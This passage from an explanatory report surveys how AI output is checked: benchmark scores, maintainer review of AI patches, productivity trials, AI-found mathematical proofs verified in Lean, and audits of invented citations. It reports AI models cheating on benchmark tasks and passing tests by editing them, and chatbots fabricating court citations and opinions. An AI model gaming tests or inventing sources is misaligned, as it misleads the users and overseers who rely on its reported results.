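The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

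For a benchmark like this, someone has to read records of what the model did to find out how it passed, which takes more work than running the tests. An undetected cheat counts as a success in the score. Ordinary users face a smaller version of this problem when they ask a model to "make the tests pass", because a model with access to the tests can do so by editing them.

### Does a reviewer accept it?

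In code review, another programmer reads a change before it becomes part of the program. Without running anything, a reviewer can notice a back door in a login page or eleven copies of a tax rate, and can object that the change solves the wrong problem. Review takes far longer than a test run and takes up the time of people who know the program well.

OpenAI's audits concentrated on tasks that models tended to fail, an approach that is better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. In a study published in March, METR (2026) instead looked mostly at patches that had passed the tests. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches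 came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency as reviewers. METR measured that inconsistency by also giving them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, of which they approved only 68%. They rejected AI patches for poor style, for breaking other parts of the program and, in the most serious cases, for failing to fix the problem. The automated tests therefore passed a substantial share of the patches with this last fault, which the tests were built to detect.

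The maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. But each model had only one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments, which put its patches at a disadvantage. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the style complaints, and newer models may also do better.

OpenAI and METR measured different things, which may explain why their results on flawed tests seem to conflict. OpenAI found tests that could reject a good patch in more than half of the problems it audited. In METR's study, the maintainers reviewed a sample of patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one of the 27 problems involved. A model that often fails may rarely produce a patch good enough for a flawed test to reject wrongly. METR's sample is also small and covers only three of the 12 projects.

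A study by He and colleagues examines what happened to review when a software company started producing much more code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change, and merging it makes it part of the program.) The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company's total had grown 3.1 times.

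The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewers examined about 84%, up from about 19%. Humans commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. Reviewers mostly handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

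Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives the growth in each group of pull requests. Those with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, about in line with the number of reviewers, while those that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The firm could get its AI tools to write as much code as it was willing to pay for, but careful reading seems to have grown only as fast as the number of people doing it.

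Among changes that people reviewed, He and colleagues also found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

### Does it hold up in use?

People who use a program supply many kinds of input for free, including ones no tester thought of, and they combine it with other programs in ways that test suites rarely reproduce. But use is the slowest check, and some of the failures it reveals harm users. Entrepreneur's *AI Wrote Your Code. Did Anyone Actually Check It?*, an opinion piece, says that a failure at Amazon in March lost 120,000 orders, and that the company blamed skipped approvals and changes released without formal review. The article attributes the failure to AI-written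 code, but judging by its own account, skipping review would have been dangerous whoever wrote the change.

Many faults also go unnoticed when people use a program. A customer whose bill is £3 too low may never mention it, and an attacker who finds a way in will want to keep it secret. Bad organisation may not cause trouble for years, until somebody has to change the program.

At the firm He and colleagues studied, the usual signs of trouble after release did not get worse. The share of pull requests made to undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the code than a new feature. The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and AI-written changes were merged about as often as others.

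He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because the firm had loosened the check that decides what merges. The share of reversals can stay low while their number grows, and neither measure counts service failures, unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to change. The developers may also have let AI write the safer changes.

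AI tools appear to speed up writing code much more than releasing working software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work on their own, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but published only 30% more releases (finished versions for users).

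Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages of the work that still need people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simple version of their model that weights the two equally, doubling the supply of code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

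The gap could have other causes. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since an AI tool may write fifty where a person would write ten, and developers can choose to put more into each release. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had multiplied in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The data can't show whether the new apps are poor or people need time to find them.

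### How much of the saved time goes on checking?

The most direct way to find out whether AI saves time overall is to time the same kind of work with and without it, counting everything up to an accepted change. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

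The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings of 74 tasks showed that they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up when AI was allowed. A job that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including about 11 minutes spent checking and repairing the AI's code. Writing instructions for the AI and waiting for its answers took up more time, while the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up.

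Other studies have found that AI speeds programmers up. In a randomised trial by Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 96 Google engineers finished one large assigned task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. The programmers in Becker's trial, by contrast, worked on large, mature projects, averaging more than a million lines of code, where they already knew what to do and the AI lacked the background. A study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

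In August 2025, METR began repeating its trial with newer tools (METR 2026). The ten programmers who returned took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls these data unreliable, mainly because programmers had begun to refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which probably hid some of the largest savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes the true saving is probably larger than the trial measured.

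Programmers give much higher figures when asked how much AI helps them. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

METR's study of AI patches and He's study of the software firm also seem to conflict. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected half of the patches that passed the tests, while AI-written changes at the firm were merged as often as other changes. METR's patches came straight from the model. At the firm, a developer had usually worked on the change with the AI before submitting it, and reviewers were under pressure to keep up. Both differences would raise the firm's merge rate, but only the developers' work means that the code was better.

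An unknown part of the firm's faster output therefore came from people doing less checking. He and colleagues count the move to automated review as part of the effect of adopting AI, which is reasonable for their purpose. But a firm that wants to know whether AI has made good software cheaper has to separate faster production from reduced human checking. The same difficulty affects an estimate by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and calculates that AI coding agents alone at least doubled the output of the company's researchers. Others at METR dispute this conclusion. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and counting merged lines can't confirm that.

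## Checking mathematical proofs by hand and by machine

Unlike a test suite, a mathematical proof can cover every case. The work of checking it depends on its length and the background knowledge it requires. Three results that AI models produced in 2026 differ greatly in both.

### A counterexample that fits on three lines

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that move points using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying coordinates and constants. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can land in the same place.

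On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao set it out two days later on his blog. With x, y and z for the coordinates, the map sends each point to a new point whose coordinates are:

- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
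- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader needs only a pencil to confirm that two points land in the same place. For the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y disappears, which leaves −1/4, 0 and 0. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The new coordinates are:

- first: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- second: −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
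- third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo the map.

The determinant takes more work to check because it is claimed to be −2 at every point. Near (0, 0, 0) the map behaves like (z, y, 2x), whose determinant is −2, but that doesn't establish the value elsewhere. A computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas exactly, can check the general case. It works out how fast each of the three new coordinates changes with x, y and z, combines the nine resulting formulas into the determinant, multiplies out the brackets and collects like terms. Everything cancels except −2. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) counts 1,329 other coefficients that could have appeared.

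Someone who distrusts the program can test the determinant at a random point. A polynomial can't equal −2 at almost every point and something else at a few, whereas a computer program with a back door can work correctly on almost every input. If this determinant were not always −2, it would equal −2 at no more than 18 points in a million when each coordinate is chosen at random from a list of a million numbers. One test would therefore catch a false claim at least 99.998% of the time.

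The map is a certificate in the sense used earlier, and other mathematicians were building on it within days. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) gives five more explicit maps and reports checking every identity in exact arithmetic. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

### A proof that needed specialists

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives infinitely many sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

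The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) calculate a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ for their version of the proof. For a set of 10⁸⁰ points, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, the extra factor would exceed 1 by about one part in 10³⁵, which counting pairs on a computer would never reveal. The mathematician Will Sawin later raised δ to 0.014, but a reader still has to follow the argument to check the disproof.

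The argument treats the points of the grid as numbers, then replaces them with a sequence of ever more elaborate number systems. Checking it requires algebraic number theory, which many specialists in arrangements of points have never studied. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine mathematicians who wrote *Remarks*, says he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, another of the nine, to check it because he knew the relevant theory.

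noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes how OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, whose companion paper runs to 19 pages. They shortened the argument as well as checking it. For example, the model had used many prime numbers at a step where one is enough. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, writes that the original proof was "completely valid" but that people had improved it significantly.

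Experts take a long time to check a proof, and one that looks right at first can still be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five were probably correct. It had been confident about a sixth but now judged it wrong.

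The unit distance proof has since gained other support. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without internet access, reached the same central idea in a 22-page draft. That is modest evidence, since two language models can make the same mistake. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a stronger check, in which the proof was translated into 14,831 lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The translation assumes two older theorems, which the researchers compared by hand with the published sources.

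### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a careful referee needs fifty hours for each manuscript, as in the earlier example, reading them all would take 36,100 hours, or about eighteen years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

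OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the main argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also repaired proofs and corrected claims in fourteen others. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is a low rate, but it reflects only what OpenAI's own audit had found by the first day.

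*OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, from Fakti.bg, reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch the company had published about half of the results without full verification. Independent checking in the following weeks covered little of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a proof checked in Lean. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the results.

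In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in model usage, or $200 each. At $100 an hour, $200 pays for two hours of a specialist's time, far less than it takes to check a long proof.

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten chapters and found no confirmed error in a main result. The assessments vary in depth, though, and one reviewer found parts of chapter 8 too compressed to check.

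An early version of the audit reported an error in a lemma (an intermediate result) in chapter 6. The formula used a letter with a bar over it for the probability of failing a test. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability of passing. The objection was correct for the altered formula but did not apply to the real one, and the auditors withdrew it. Human readers therefore produce false alarms too, and a reader should check the original page before accepting an objection that depends on a single symbol.

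### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof written in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. For example, this line proves the fact about even numbers from an earlier section:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by omega
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that the equation holds for all natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, where `by omega` runs a built-in procedure that searches for a proof and writes it out in small logical steps.

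In Lean, a small piece of the program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. If a procedure that searches for proofs has a bug and produces a bad step, the kernel rejects it. Lean is useful for checking AI output because, as long as the kernel is sound, it doesn't matter whether a person, a procedure or a language model found the proof.

Kernels can also have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had some, and that people have written versions of its kernel in several programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others, so checking a proof with several makes a mistake much less likely to get through.

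There are simpler ways for a file to look like a proof when it isn't one. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and only issues a warning. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and could even declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any use of `sorry`, and a normal proof relies on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the whole project should compile, including the file that contains the main theorem.

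The largest test of this procedure so far came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

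The check of Alpöge's proof had four parts. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained no executable code, so nothing malicious in Alpöge's files could interfere.

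Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one of the checkers took about 28 minutes to accept the proof and another took just over three minutes. Alpöge began concentrated work on the problem on 6 October and reached the proof in mid-November.

### What formalisation costs

Formalisation, the translation of an ordinary proof into Lean or a similar language, used to be the laborious part. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says it was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. The four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, was proved in 1976 but not formally proved until 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. For part of that time, no one was trying to formalise it.

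In November 2019 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, wrote down a proof so intricate that he wasn't sure it was right. A year later he asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported in July that Lean had confirmed the proof.

Language models have since cut this to hours in some cases. In an account reproduced by skybrian, a writer received a 12-page AI-generated argument in July 2026, refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which Claude Fable produced within four hours.

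OpenAI has published figures for a much harder proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents working together took about 88 hours to find a proof that it can. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to formalise and check the proof.

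The ratio of elapsed times is 17 divided by 88, or about 0.19. The ratio in money is unknown because OpenAI doesn't say how much computing the 17 hours used. The figures come from OpenAI's own account of one successful case, and ordinary users don't have 10,000 agents.

Formalisation also spares readers from repeating each other's work, because once a proof has been translated, anyone can rerun the check by computer. People still have to check that the formal statements match the intended theorems. For the ten August results, noze counts twelve such statements to read instead of 249 pages.

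### Is it the right theorem?

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this can prove that two different numbers have a difference of 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

The Riemann hypothesis was easy in this respect because Mathlib already contained the statement. OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations behind much of particle physics, needed a committee of five physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they compared the formal statement with the first half of the Yang–Mills Millennium Prize problem, the only half the proof addresses, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November.

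In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The version of the problem that OpenAI says it solved, statement C in the official description, allows such a force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions whether a result with an outside force meets the prize criteria. It also treats OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt, but that decision is weak evidence either way.

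On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result that involves no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

The Clay Institute works far more slowly than the proof checkers. On 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider a prize.

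### Is the printed proof right?

AI companies often publish a paper alongside the Lean code, and checking one doesn't necessarily check the other, though readers may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the formula equals 1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and used it to write a valid proof. Because Lean checked the model's proof instead of the user's, its approval was no evidence that the user's argument was correct.

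They found a similar mismatch between the printed and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds one function in terms of another and its derivatives. The printed version requires four more derivatives of the second function than it controls of the first, while the closest Lean version requires five more. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and Lean hasn't checked the stronger printed version.

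Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Anyone who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work still has to check the printed argument.

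Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no method can faithfully translate every piece of mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether programs halt. Like the halting result, this limit applies to methods that must handle every case, and a specialist can still compare one particular paper with its formal version.

Formalisation can also expose errors in published mathematics. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes formalising a theorem from quantum computing theory. The printed theorem required a number k to be at least md, but a later step works only if k is at least 400md. The conclusion still held after the condition was corrected.

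### Is it new, and does anyone understand it?

Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show that it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Bloom's website had listed those problems as open, which he explained meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Lean can't check whether a proof is new, since its kernel would accept an old proof as readily as a new one. Checking novelty means searching the literature and asking specialists, and failing to find an earlier solution doesn't show that none exists.

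Checking a result may not explain why it holds. Tao calls the check of the Jacobian counterexample "extremely quick", but says that in its raw form the construction looks like "a massive miracle". He wrote his blog post as a "digestion" exercise, meant to explain the example with as few miracles as possible. He recast the conjecture as a claim that a polynomial map which never sends two nearby points to the same place can't send two distant points to the same place either, and then built the counterexample from that description.

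Working out why the counterexample works led to new results as well as a better explanation. Gao credits David Speyer with a geometric account in which the map sweeps along the tangent lines of a curve. The resulting construction gives counterexamples in every dimension above two. Checking the original three-line counterexample would not have shown how to find others.

Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude worked out parts of it in areas where he isn't an expert, and he warns that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". His incomplete understanding matters little for the many published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, because they depend only on its being true. But mathematicians who hoped that a proof would explain the primes have to wait until someone understands it, and proof checkers don't shorten that work.

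### Proving that a program is correct

The same method can show that a program works on every input. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct for all possible inputs. The proof covers only the Lean version, so it guarantees nothing about the original. Compression is also unusually easy to specify, because the central requirement is that unpacking a packed file returns the original file. For the login page with a hidden back door, a proof that only people with the right password can get in would rule out the secret string, however many possible strings there are. But somebody would first have to specify exactly what should happen when a customer forgets a password, an employee needs access to an account or a session expires. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing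 specifications like this one becomes a larger share of the work of verification.

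## Checking citations by looking them up

A citation points the reader to the evidence for a claim. It is less useful for checking than a certificate, such as the factors of a number, because a reader who finds the cited paper still has to read it and decide whether to believe it.

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. They write about health information, but the questions apply to any citation, and each usually takes longer to answer than the one before.

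| Question | What the reader does | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Types the title or identifier into a catalogue | Seconds |
| Does it say what the writer claims? | Finds the passage and reads it | Minutes |
| Is it sound and fairly chosen? | Judges the methods and looks for other evidence | Hours, or an expert's help |

These times are for sources available online. Seeing a letter in an archive can take much longer, as a later section on historical claims explains.

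### One citation, three questions

Suppose a chatbot writes that experienced programmers work 20% faster with AI, and cites METR's 2025 trial with 16 open-source programmers. The citation's title, authors and year are correct.

A search for the title finds the paper in seconds, which confirms that it exists. The paper also contains the 20% figure, but that is how much time the programmers believed afterwards that AI had saved them, when it had actually slowed them down. A reader who searches the paper for "20%" has to read the sentence around the number to see that the citation is wrong, which takes a couple of minutes.

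Suppose the chatbot then changes the claim to say that AI makes experienced programmers 19% slower. The paper supports this for the people and tools in its trial, but it is a poor sole source for a general claim, because Google's trial and METR's repeat with newer tools both suggested that AI saved time. Someone new to the subject might need an afternoon to find and weigh these studies, while a specialist who has already read them might need a minute.

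### Does the source exist?

Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article's record, and published court decisions have reference numbers. So a computer can look up thousands of citations with little human work. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A flagged citation may still refer to a real decision that the collection lacks.

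*Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes a similar check of published science, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. His team took 21.6 million references with DOIs from 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and related fields. A program compared the cited titles with publication databases and flagged 1,135 references. Two experts examined a random sample of 400 and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious.

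If the sample is typical, about 160 of the flagged references were not fictitious. That means the check wrongly flagged fewer than one in 100,000 real references, but one flag in seven was still wrong because invented references are so rare among the millions of real ones. Invented references are becoming more common, and the share of papers with a flagged reference rose from 6.3 in 10,000 in 2023 to 23 in 10,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

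The miss rate of Topaz's program is unknown and may be high. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone cited works that don't exist. Even if all 111 million references dated from 2025, that would be about one in 750, compared with one in 19,000 in Topaz's audit. The two audits covered different collections of papers, and Topaz's program would have missed any invented reference without a DOI.

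Newer models may be putting an end to invented references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarizes a *Nature* report on an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the latest models almost never cited non-existent work. Topaz cautioned that invented references in papers have still increased since 2023, probably because people use language models more, including older ones.

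Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, keeps a database of court cases involving material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he counts legal decisions, mostly ones in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. The database therefore omits invented material that nobody noticed.

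The number of decisions fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But part of the fall may be due to delays in recording decisions. Subtracting those four figures from his total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, whereas Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on 29 December 2025. Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

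The best-known case in the database is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the opposing lawyers challenged the citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Those copies could not verify the citations, because a look-up is useful only if the catalogue is independent of whatever produced the citation. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the two lawyers had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record.

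Even a perfect look-up would miss many of the errors that courts deal with, because someone has to open the source to find a misdescribed case or a false quotation. LawDistrict, which sells legal documents online, sorted 3,609 documented errors by type. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases that the filer had misdescribed, and 20% were quotations that don't appear in the opinion.

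### Does it say what the writer claims?

Stanford researchers built SourceCheckup, published in 2025, to test whether the sources chatbots cite for medical answers support those answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* summarises an earlier preprint. The most advanced model the researchers tested was GPT-4 with retrieval, which looks up documents before it answers. Its sources did not support 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

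The newest comparable figures are no better, though they concern a different product. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, on medical topics. An automated judge called HallOumi compared 12,175 statements with the pages they cited and found support for 47.1%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation, and the researchers could not determine whether 2,618 more were supported because at least one cited page was unreadable. Across all three groups, the check confirmed support for about 29% of the statements.

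A statement may be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, and HallOumi can make mistakes. If it rejected 30% of the supported statements and accepted 10% of the unsupported ones, about 62% of the statements it judged would actually be supported, not 47%.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, ran a larger test across many subjects. They put 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities to ten models from five companies, and another model judged 761,495 of the citations in the answers. It rated 30.6% of the citations as distorting their sources, mostly by stating something the source didn't contain. The rate ranged from 12.3% for the best model to 44.9% for the worst. The judging model's ratings closely matched those of human annotators on samples of 200 citations, but several of the tested models are no longer current.

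Legal research tools that search real case law before answering also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put the rate between 17% and 33%.

Many published checks confirm only that a source exists, which can make errors harder to find. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a preprint comparing six medical AI research systems, reports that verifying and repairing references raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A reviewer objected that the preprint shows only that the replacement references exist, not that they are relevant to the claims. Replacing an invented reference with a real but irrelevant one raises this kind of score, but a reader who could have caught the invented one in seconds now has to read the source.

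### Is it sound and fairly chosen?

Seo and colleagues also rated whether each source was of a suitable type for its subject. A personal blog might be suitable for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. They found that 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable sources. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but distorted 42.3% of them, while Claude Haiku distorted 12.3% and chose unsuitable sources for 30.1%. Judging from Seo's figures, about half of the citations failed at least one of the two tests.

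This rating depends on the type of source, so a badly designed study in a medical journal would pass. METR's 2025 trial would also pass, even if it were the only evidence cited on AI and programming speed.

Some defects are easy to find because somebody has already recorded them. Lawyers use citators, services that track whether later courts have overturned a decision, though the established ones require paid subscriptions. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. It is much harder to find out whether a writer has ignored better opposing evidence, because the reader has to search for something the text never mentions.

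### Who does the looking up?

Looking up a reference takes seconds, but someone has to do it for every reference. The papers in Topaz's audit each had about 43 references with a DOI. Looking them all up takes about 22 minutes at half a minute each. Reading the relevant passages takes more than three and a half hours at five minutes each, and judging each source for two hours takes over two working weeks. In early 2026 about one paper in 435 had a suspicious reference, so a referee who looked up every reference by hand would spend about 160 hours for each such paper. A program can do it with far less work, but a journal has to run one. Yin found that journals and the moderators of preprint sites catch only a fraction of the invented references.

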